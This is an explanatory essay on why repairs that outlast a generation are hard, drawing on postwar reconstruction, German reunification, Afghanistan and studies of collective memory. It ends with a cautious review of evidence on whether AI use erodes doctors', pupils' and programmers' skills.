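Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion in goods and money, mostly as grants, from April 1948 to the end of 1951. By 1951, the region's industrial output was about 35% above its 1938 level. The plan was also politically easy to sustain. A Republican Congress passed it for a Democratic president, and it was meant to end by 1952, so it did not depend on a hostile successor renewing it.

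Historians disagree about how much of the recovery the Marshall Plan caused. British and French industry had already returned to roughly prewar output when the first shipments arrived, and the aid was worth only 2% to 3% of the recipients' income each year. The historian Alan Milward argued that Western Europe would have recovered without it. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen, in *The Marshall Plan* (1993), agreed that the sums were too small to explain the boom, but thought the conditions attached to the money pushed governments towards open markets and stable finances.

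After the war, Europe lacked coal, machinery and dollars more than it lacked people who could run a factory or a ministry. Similarly, the World Bank says most of Europe and Japan recovered quickly because they had long-established institutions and well-educated populations, and had fought an external enemy rather than a civil war. By the end of 1950, West German industry was producing more than it had in 1936, but the university departments that had dismissed their Jewish scientists were still behind thirty years later.

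### Paying for the war until 1979

West Germany also ran a much slower programme of its own. By 1950, about eight million people who had fled or been expelled from eastern Europe were living there, many with almost nothing. Bombing had ruined millions of others, while their neighbours might still own an undamaged house or factory. A 1952 law made people who had kept their property pay half its value, after an allowance, into a fund for those who had lost theirs.

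Few owners could have paid half their wealth at once without selling their property, so the law let them pay in quarterly instalments until 1979. Spread over thirty years, half of a property's value is about 1.7% a year before interest, which many could pay out of income. The government also based the charge on property values from June 1948, so the instalments became easier to afford as prices and wages rose, and owners had less reason each year to campaign against them.

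The levy outlasted four chancellors and a change of ruling party in 1969. A programme with a 5% chance of being ended each year has only about a one-in-four chance of lasting 27 years. The levy had unusually good protection because the refugees made up about a sixth of the population, could vote against any politician who wanted to end the payments, and had their own party, which joined the government in 1953.

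People kept the compensation they had received after the levy ended, but it did not restore the lives they had lost. Bauer, Braun and Kvasnicka compared refugees with West Germans who had been in a similar position before the war in *The Economic Integration of Forced Migrants* (2013). Twenty-five years after their flight, the refugees still had substantially lower incomes and were less likely to own a house. Former farm workers were an exception, earning more than similar locals because losing their old jobs had pushed them out of badly paid farm work. The refugees' children showed much the same pattern in the labour market, so a government could finish thirty years of compensation for lost property while the harm to careers passed to the next generation.

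### Twelve years in the American South

The United States abandoned a reconstruction on its own territory. When the Civil War ended in 1865, the federal government had to rebuild the governments of the defeated Southern states. It also tried to establish equal citizenship, which the South had never had, for about four million people freed from slavery. In 1867, Congress put most of the South under military rule and required the states to let Black men vote. Constitutional amendments followed in 1868 and 1870. About 2,000 Black men held public office during these years, according to the historian Eric Foner.

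White Southerners fought the new governments with votes and violence, and Northern voters gradually lost interest in defending them. A financial crisis in 1873 turned attention to the economy. The following year the Democrats, who opposed federal intervention in the South, won control of the House of Representatives. After the disputed presidential election of 1876, Rutherford Hayes withdrew the soldiers protecting the last Republican governments in Louisiana and South Carolina, and both governments collapsed in April 1877.

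Black Southerners kept some of the rights they gained during Reconstruction for years after it ended. In Louisiana, more than 130,000 were registered to vote in 1896, nearly twenty years after federal troops left. Then the state adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them, and by 1900 only about 5,300 remained on the rolls. Someone judging Reconstruction ten or fifteen years after it ended might have expected more of it to last.

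Congress did not restore effective protection for Black voters until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote then rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years. Voter registration was therefore quick to restore, but the damage lasted for most of a century because no government with the power to repair it was willing to try.

Two parts of Reconstruction survived. The amendments stayed in the Constitution, and Congress relied on the Fifteenth to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Black Southerners also kept the education they had gained, which was much harder for state governments to take away than the vote, and passed it on. The share of Black Americans who could not read or write fell from about 80% in 1870 to about 45% in 1900.

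### Germany's unfinished convergence

East Germany joined West Germany in October 1990. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised that the east would soon become a "flourishing landscape". In 1991, the east's output per person, excluding Berlin, was about a third of the western level. A building boom helped raise it to about 60% by the mid-1990s, but then it almost stopped rising. Thirty-five years after unification, it is roughly 70%.

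At least one economist expected a long wait. In 1991, Robert Barro pointed out that poor regions of the United States had closed only about 2% of their income gap with rich ones each year. At a constant rate b, the share of the gap that remains after t years is

remaining gap = exp(−bt)

Under Barro's rule, a poorer region closes about 2% of its income gap with a richer one each year, so half the gap remains after 35 years. Economists measure this gap in logarithms of income, so a region that starts at a third of the richer region's income reaches about 58% of it in that time, not the 67% it would reach if the gap were measured in income itself. Eastern Germany has caught up faster than the rule predicts, but nearly all of the extra progress came in the first five years after reunification.

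The way Germany unified made reconstruction harder. The currency union of July 1990 converted eastern wages into West German marks at one to one, and most eastern factories could not afford to pay them. Industrial output fell by more than half. The east got new roads and telephone lines, but over the following decades about 1.2 million more people moved from east to west than in the other direction, and many of those who left were young and well trained.

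Western taxpayers and successive governments kept paying. Germany introduced a special income tax surcharge in 1991 and gave the eastern states extra federal money under two long agreements, the second of which ran until 2019. Most estimates of the total, including pensions and benefits, are well above a trillion euros. The eastern economy did not slump when the second agreement ended, but pensions and ordinary payments between regions still flow east, so nobody knows how it would do without them.

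One generation was not enough to bring output per person in eastern Germany up to the western level, even with a rich country's laws, courts and money available from the first day. Parts of the east have nearly reached the level of the poorest western states, so whether this counts as a failure depends on the agreed target.

### Twenty years in Afghanistan, one year at a time

The United States supported reconstruction in Afghanistan for twenty years but never planned for an effort that long. Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to oversee the spending. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) said the work could be described as "20 one-year reconstruction efforts, rather than one 20-year effort".

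American officials kept expecting to leave soon. CBS News' *20-year U.S. effort in Afghanistan "marked by many failures"* reports that one of those who designed the Afghan army told auditors that American troops were supposed to be gone by 2004. Sopko (2020), then the inspector general, told Congress that most soldiers, diplomats and civilian staff went home after a year or less. Their replacements arrived knowing little about what had already been tried or why it had failed. As a result, about once a year the programme lost much of the knowledge its staff had gained.

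Short deadlines also affected how officials spent the money. SIGAR found that they committed too few resources at first, then sharply increased troops and spending during an 18-month surge that began in 2009. Under pressure to show results, agencies spent quickly, and powerful Afghans diverted much of the money for their own purposes. The increased corruption weakened the government, which officials took as a reason to spend more. After 2011, they reduced troops and aid on a timetable, often without considering whether Afghan institutions could cope.

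By mid-2021, Congress had provided about $144.7 billion to rebuild Afghanistan, far more than the Marshall Plan cost after adjusting for inflation, according to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025). Lawfare gives a total of $148.2 billion, which includes money appropriated up to 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that about $88 billion went into building Afghan armed forces, which collapsed in August 2021. Western Europe received less money under the Marshall Plan for a population several times larger, but it already had tax offices and armies that people obeyed.

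The reconstruction of Afghanistan might have failed even under a single twenty-year plan. SIGAR's evidence comes from more than 760 interviews and thousands of documents, which can't show what would have happened if officials had planned further ahead. Besides short planning, the auditors blamed the fighting, confused aims and ignorance of the country, and concluded that the United States was not equipped for the task, whatever the budget. Even at the speed of the 20 fastest countries, an average fragile state would need 41 years, about twice as long, to reach the World Bank's threshold for the rule of law. Few of those 20 countries had to build courts while an insurgency was attacking them.

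Reconstruction in Afghanistan produced some real gains. SIGAR reported that fewer children were dying and more people could read, though it doubted that the country could sustain this progress. The Taliban have since closed secondary schools and universities to women and girls. Women who had already qualified as doctors still have their skills, but no other women can now enter an Afghan university to train as their replacements.

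## What changes when repair takes longer than a generation

Most of the last Afghan women to qualify as doctors before the Taliban's university ban of December 2022 were in their twenties, so they can practise until about 2060. A government that lifted the ban in 2035 would find many of them still at work and able to teach, but one that lifted it in 2060 would find almost none. Afghanistan won't lose medicine altogether, because men still train as doctors there, but a profession that stops training anyone loses its skill when its last experts retire.

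Over 25 to 30 years, most of the surgeons and engineers working at the start of a repair retire, many of the voters who agreed to pay for it die, and fewer people remember why it was needed. An election can replace every minister, but the surgeons and engineers stay in their jobs.

### The last date for starting

Suppose a country has the 100 experts it needs. They qualify at 35, retire at 65 and are spread evenly across those ages. Then the country stops training new ones, and about three retire each year. A later government decides to rebuild the profession. As in the earlier training-pipeline calculation, each expert can train one successor at a time, which takes ten years, so only experts who are under 55 when training starts will still be working when their trainees qualify.

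| Years without training before repair starts | Experts still working | Experts who can finish training someone | Restoration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 50 | 10 years |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 30 years |
| 15 | 50 | 17 | 40 years |
| 19 | 37 | 3 | 70 years |
| 20 | 33 | 0 | No recovery without outside help |

The longer a government waits to start restoration, the longer restoration takes. Waiting ten years instead of five triples the restoration time. After twenty years, a third of the experts are still working, so patients or customers may not have noticed much wrong. But none of those experts has time to train a successor.

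The deadline for starting, in years after training stops, is

deadline = retirement age − age of the youngest expert − years of training

In the example, that is 65 − 35 − 10 = 20 years. If recruitment had already stopped and the youngest expert were 45, it would be 10 years.

A government can postpone the deadline by five years if it pays experts to work until 70. After the deadline, no amount of spending will bring back the teachers. Twenty years is five four-year terms, so four governments in a row could leave the problem to their successors without missing the deadline, although each delay would make the repair take longer.

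### Who pays and who benefits

Many people who pay for a 40-year repair won't live to see it finished. If voters are spread evenly between ages 18 and 80 and all die at 80, then 65% of those who could vote when the repair began will be dead when it ends. The median voter is 49 and has 31 years left, so a majority will live to see the result only if the repair takes less than 31 years, or roughly one generation.

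In Barnfield's British survey, support did not collapse at about that point, as it should have if people voted only for what they would receive themselves. But nobody in the survey had to pay. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues used small amounts of real money to test people's generosity to later groups.

Researchers recruited Americans online and put them in groups of five, which they called generations. The first group received a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance that another group would follow, so groups that always took 50 would earn an expected total of 250 units, compared with 100 if the first group took everything.

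When each person decided alone, 68% of players took no more than a fair share of 10 units. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none was left for a fourth group.

Hauser and colleagues then let the groups vote. Each player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. Under this rule, all 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

Voting made such a difference because it required fewer players to be fair. Suppose fair players take exactly 10 units and the rest take 20. When players decide alone, all five have to be fair. If each is fair with probability 0.68, that happens in about 15% of groups (0.68⁵). With a median vote, three fair players are enough, and 81% of groups have at least three. Voting also made people more generous, perhaps because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. The share of fair players rose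 to 88%, which would give 99% of groups a fair majority.

The vote had to bind everyone to protect the pool reliably. In another version, three players were bound by a vote among themselves and the other two took what they liked. When Hauser and colleagues simulated long games from the players' real decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5% under the partial one. That 1.5% works out to a survival rate of about 76% per generation, but a pool needs every generation to preserve it, just as a long programme needs every government to renew it.

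In 2018, a team led by the economist Colin Camerer replicated the main result, the benefit of voting. The team repeated 21 social science experiments first published in *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of the findings replicated.

The game's implications for slow repair are less clear. Taking a fair share cost a player about 50 cents. Everyone knew exactly how much the group could take, whereas voters considering a real repair can doubt both the forecast and the government. An empty pool also stayed empty, so players could avoid doing damage but never repair it. Someone who would leave a full pool for strangers might still refuse to refill one that other people had emptied.

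### How long a flood is remembered

People who have lived through a disaster readily guard against the next one. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) looked for signs of how long this caution lasts. They studied seven extreme floods of the Vltava, which runs through Prague, between 1118 and 1845. They measured how high 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded around the time of these floods stood above the nearest river or stream.

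In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years, they again built about as low as before the flood. Fanta and colleagues found no further change in the third and fourth generations. They think the caution depended on living witnesses, and that written chronicles did little to replace them.

The heights fit that explanation but don't prove it. The same rise and fall appeared in the rest of the Czech lands, outside the Vltava's basin, where the rise was even larger. Fanta and colleagues point out that many of these floods struck much of central Europe. That may well be right, but it leaves the study without an unflooded area for comparison. The founders may also have remembered the danger and decided that daily access to water mattered more than protection from a flood every century or two. As the population grew, there was less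 safe land to choose from.

Some evidence suggests that people did pass the lesson on. In the Vltava's basin, settlements founded after the later floods stood higher than those founded after the earlier ones. But this could be because later settlers were moving into hillier country.

*The Economist* drew a modern parallel, according to the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague, where the three researchers work. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Louisiana's governor vowed that nothing like it would happen again. Congress approved new flood defences within weeks, but they were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city forty years later.

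Families can stay cautious about building on low ground for 25 years even if voters lose interest in flood protection much sooner. In surveys taken after Katrina, it almost vanished from voters' top priorities within two years. Avoiding low ground takes little effort when a family chooses where to build, but paying for levees every year takes more commitment. A long repair is more like paying for levees because it also needs sustained commitment. When the damage is a lost skill or service, people may also forget how well things once worked and accept the worse state as normal.

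### When new people help

A new generation replacing an older one can also help a repair, if the older generation's habits are the obstacle. East Germans lived for four decades under a communist government that controlled most of the economy. Their views on the state after 1990 give some idea of how quickly such habits change, though wanting a larger state is a political opinion and not a form of damage.

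Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a large German survey that asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people needing care. In 1997, easterners were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar westerners to say it was mainly or only the state's job. By 2002, the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the group.

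At that pace, the gaps would close 11 to 35 years after 1997. Including the seven years from unification to 1997, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimate that the whole process would take roughly 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations.

To find out how much of the change came from people changing their minds, the researchers repeated the analysis with only those who had answered in both years. In this group, the gap between easterners and westerners narrowed by about a third less. They concluded that two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds and one third from older people dying and younger ones taking their place. Easterners born in 1930 or earlier were 21 to 49 percentage points more likely than westerners of the same age to favour the state, compared with 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975.

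About a third of the original difference arose because the east was poorer and gained more from redistribution, rather than from habit, according to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. By 2002, westerners had also moved towards favouring a larger role for the state on three of the five questions.

The estimate of 20 to 40 years assumed that the gap would keep closing at the same speed, but it didn't. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, easterners still favoured state support more than westerners did. At the pace of the previous 15 years, the gap over support for the unemployed would close by about 2025, but the gap over support for the sick would take another 98 years. Individuals' views had almost stopped converging after 2002, so most of the change after that came from younger generations replacing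 older ones.

Even generational replacement did not fully change views, because parents pass theirs on. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the east were more likely to want the state to support families and the old, although they had never lived under communism. The sample had fewer than 900 people, and the two groups did not clearly differ on the other three questions. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a new generation starts without its parents' views.

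### Trust after the Stasi

Trust may return more slowly than opinions change. In the 1980s, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 142,000 unofficial informers who secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether this surveillance had left people less trusting long after the Stasi closed.

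Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already restless. But its district offices chose how heavily to spy, while the government in East Berlin decided almost everything else. So Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of district borders, where people lived under much the same conditions except for the number of informers. They classified people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, including those who had since moved.

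An average county had 3.8 active informers per thousand inhabitants. An extra 1.4 informers per thousand lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 46th percentile. This effect is small, but the most heavily watched county had about nine more informers per thousand than the least watched. An extra 1.4 informers per thousand also lowered incomes by an average of 84 euros a month.

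The survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, 13 and 18 years after unification. The lower trust in those years is an example of hysteresis, a system's failure to return to its old state after the cause of the change is removed, but it doesn't show that the damage is permanent. Nobody had measured these people's trust before 1990, so it may have been recovering slowly. Everyone in the study had lived under the Stasi, so the results can't show whether their children are more trusting.

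One possible reason for slow recovery is that people who distrust strangers can avoid them, and so never find out that most would have been honest. East Germans, by contrast, had to deal with the new state, which gave them a chance to revise their opinion of it.

### A loss for life

Someone who is 50 when a 40-year repair begins will be 90 when it ends. About one in four Americans who reach 50 live that long. Most people of that age will live with the loss for the rest of their lives, whether or not later governments finish the work.

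The table shows how much of a person's remaining life passes before a repair is complete. It assumes that everyone lives to 85 and that nobody benefits from a repair until it is finished.

| Age when repair starts | 10-year repair | 20-year repair | 40-year repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 27% | 53% |
| 30 | 18% | 36% | 73% |
| 50 | 29% | 57% | 100% |
| 70 | 67% | 100% | 100% |

These figures understate the loss when people need something only at a certain age. If a country's schools collapse when a child is eight and take ten years to restore, the child will be eighteen when they reopen. The repair takes a third of a generation and would appear in the table as a modest loss, but the child has missed almost all of their schooling. Adults can sometimes catch up, but they seldom have ten years to do it.

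By this standard, much damage is irreversible for some people, including damage that a country repairs quickly. West German industry soon recovered from the war, but many refugees were still worse off than similar locals a generation later, a loss that national averages can hide.

People also care about what happens after they die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do, such as teaching or medical research, would seem far less worthwhile if we knew that humanity would end soon after our deaths. A teacher of 50 may therefore be glad to help rebuild a school system that will recover when she is 90. That gives her a reason to support the repair, but it doesn't replace what she has lost in the meantime.

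A government that wants to help people her age has to offer something other than restoration, such as money or a substitute that works sooner. West Germany used part of its burden-sharing levy to pay pensions to people who had lost their livelihoods in the war and were too old to build new ones.

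## Which human capacities AI use has been shown to erode

Wars and budget cuts can erode people's skills, and so can leaving the practice to a machine. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether AI has this effect, and their findings vary by capacity. AI might weaken a skill that someone already has, or keep a beginner from acquiring it. It might also replace the junior jobs in which people become experts, or leave an organisation unable to do its own work once the software is gone.

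### Polyps that experienced doctors missed

The best-known evidence of a weakened skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

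*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used AI only on some days, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies unaided. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

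The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors had decades of practice and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so three months was very little time for them to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If attention is the problem, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, and doctors might recover soon after they stop expecting help.

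The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. The Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou also raised the missing times in a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), and found it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients examined without AI.

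The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. The detection rate was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% the doctors managed before they had AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish doctors had only become worse at working unaided, a gain of 8 points should have more than made up for it. So either AI helps much less than the trials suggest, or something else lowered detection in those months. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, and think some trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing AI-assisted work with unaided work that had already suffered from AI use.

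The drop was also very uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, and the men's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates in one period tend to be followed by rates closer to average in the next. Doctors found just as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

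### Longer studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer, tracking them before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study. This time the researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

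| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group was also still learning during the trial, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill.

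Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That is plausible, though nobody has tested the same doctors in both situations.

A Japanese team led by Taishi Okumura followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in the examinations they did without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this a reassuring signal but noted that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Here too, improvement from three years of practice could hide a small loss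 of skill.

There is even less evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' diagnoses and concluded that the evidence of harm came from single studies or weak designs and didn't establish how large or lasting the effects were. Some of that evidence concerns doctors following incorrect AI advice, which they can do without having lost any skill. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans.

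An older example comes from aviation, where the automation was not AI in today's sense. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), asked airline pilots to land by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who get few chances to do this at work, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The study tested each pilot only once, so it shows a difference between the two groups but not how quickly any pilot got worse.

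### Skills that never form

The evidence on beginners is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned them to use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, on topics that made up around 15% of the term's mathematics.

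One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All three groups then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the textbook group.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
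|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The 17% drop is relative, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 points on the test, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues attribute the drop to pupils using the program as a "crutch" during practice.

GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, so the damage came from how the software was designed and used, and schools can change both. But its users learned no more than the textbook group, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. A teacher who looked only at practice work would have overestimated how much they had learned. The study used a 2023 model that got many of the problems wrong. Pupils using a current model would probably get more correct answers, but whether they would learn more is an open question.

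A smaller experiment found a similar effect in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a code library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group had barely saved any time. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. However, the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

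The effect can appear within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also from 2026, reports experiments in which people used AI for about ten minutes and then had to continue without it. They did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked without AI throughout.

None of this proves that a generation of pupils is failing to learn mathematics, because a school term contains far more than four sessions and a pupil who misunderstands a topic in October may understand it by March. A June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, makes a broader claim about pupils' mathematics, but FutureEd, an American education think tank, notes that it has not yet been peer reviewed. One of its researchers worries that pupils may also be letting AI think for them in writing and science, but this is still a guess.

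Teachers use AI too, and a poorly prepared lesson can harm a whole class. In spring 2025, Alp Sungu, who also worked on the high school experiment, ran another with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of Turkish private schools. The draft paper on it is titled *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Sungu told FutureEd that he thinks teachers are using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input. The experiment concerns the quality of their teaching, not whether they have become less able to plan a lesson unaided.

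### Fewer first jobs

A profession can lose its future experts even if the people working in it today keep their skills. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. The gap matters because people enter the training pipeline at these ages.

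It is less clear that AI caused the fall. Remote work may explain more of it, and the two explanations are hard to separate because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also jobs people can do from home. Remote work could plausibly make beginners less attractive to employers. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, 2023) found that software engineers received more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that this mattered most for young engineers. If remote work is the main cause, the pipeline is still shrinking, but restricting AI would do little to restore it.

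Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates, which is good news for them but doesn't contradict the Stanford figure. Programming loses a beginner when a graduate who wanted to be a programmer takes a job in a shop or goes back to university, but that graduate is not unemployed.

Even a 19% fall in recruitment would take a long time to shrink a profession. If careers last 30 years and a profession takes on 19% fewer beginners for five years, it ends up about 3% smaller than it would have been. It would take the full 30 years to become 19% smaller. (The Stanford figure compares groups of workers and doesn't measure recruitment directly, so this is only an indication of scale.)

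Employers may not notice the loss until late. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that managers see plausible AI output, conclude that it has replaced the skill behind it, and hire fewer people, which later leaves them with too few employees who understand the systems well enough to repair them. Salesforce, an American software company, has said that AI reduced some of its need for engineers and customer service staff. But Rohde's argument relies on other people's research and includes no new data on whether firms that hired fewer beginners later ran short of experts.

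### When an organisation can't take the work back

The clearest test of whether an organisation has lost its know-how is to remove the software and see whether the staff can still do the work. Firms seldom do this on purpose, and those that do have little reason to publicise the result.

*The Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes one such firm. It had used software to keep accounts of fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and to calculate how much value they lost each year. When the firm gave up the software, its accountants discovered that they no longer knew how to do parts of the work. This is a single case involving conventional accounting software, but it resembles the loss of Fogbank, where the American nuclear agency thought it could repeat a process that almost nobody remembered.

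Comparable cases involving AI are hard to find. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) examines what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system, using Amazon as an example. Between 2014 and 2017, the company developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon abandoned it because it had learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's recruiters might have become worse at judging applicants while using the tool, or kept judging them partly as the tool did, but Frimpong acknowledges that no verified account exists either way. Recruiters reportedly looked at the ratings without relying on them alone, which makes a serious loss of judgement less likely.

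### Trust and civic judgement

The evidence is even thinner for public trust and civic judgement. None of the experiments with doctors, pupils and programmers tested whether people who ask AI about politics become worse at weighing a claim on their own, or whether they trust other people less. Researchers would need to measure both before people started using AI heavily, and for many people it is already too late.

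The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how an algorithm can damage confidence in a government. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning system to flag possibly fraudulent applications, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Frimpong counts this as lasting damage to the state's legitimacy. But the resignation doesn't show how many people lost trust or for how long, and the harm came from officials' decisions as well as from software. The case also provides no evidence about citizens who rely on AI themselves.

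### A skill lost or a skill no longer needed

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Few people can still work out a square root on paper, and hardly anyone needs to. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar may be happening to doctors in Poland. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. They argue that it becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong.

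Whether patients gain overall depends on how much the AI adds and how often doctors have it. Take a centre that starts with a detection rate of 28.4%. If AI adds the 8 points reported in trials, the rate with AI is 36.4%. If unaided detection meanwhile falls to 22.4%, as in Poland, and the centre uses AI in a share *a* of its examinations, then

average detection = 36.4*a* + 22.4(1 − *a*)

This exceeds the original 28.4% once *a* is above 43%, so a centre that used AI most of the time would find more adenomas than before, even though its doctors had become worse at finding them without it. With the detection rates actually recorded in Poland, 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, it would find fewer than before however often it used AI. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses, and the study can't show which calculation is closer to the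 truth.

Breast screening shows the same trade-off, with better evidence of benefit. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Radiologists therefore get less practice. As long as they still have to check the AI, some of them need to be able to read a scan without it.

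The comparison with calculators works less well for pupils. An experienced engineer who lets AI do the algebra already understands it and can tell when an answer looks wrong. A pupil who never learns algebra may not be able to judge the AI's answer, and also loses the subjects that build on algebra.

### How long researchers have followed people

All these studies are short compared with the generational horizon of 25 to 30 years.

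| Study | People tested | Time covered | Were they still using AI at the time of the last tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors | About 3 months before AI and 3 after | Yes, on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | On average, about 1 year to the last phase for experienced doctors and 2 for the others | No |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 doctors | 3 years | Yes, in other examinations |
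| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Four sessions in one term | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | One sitting | No |

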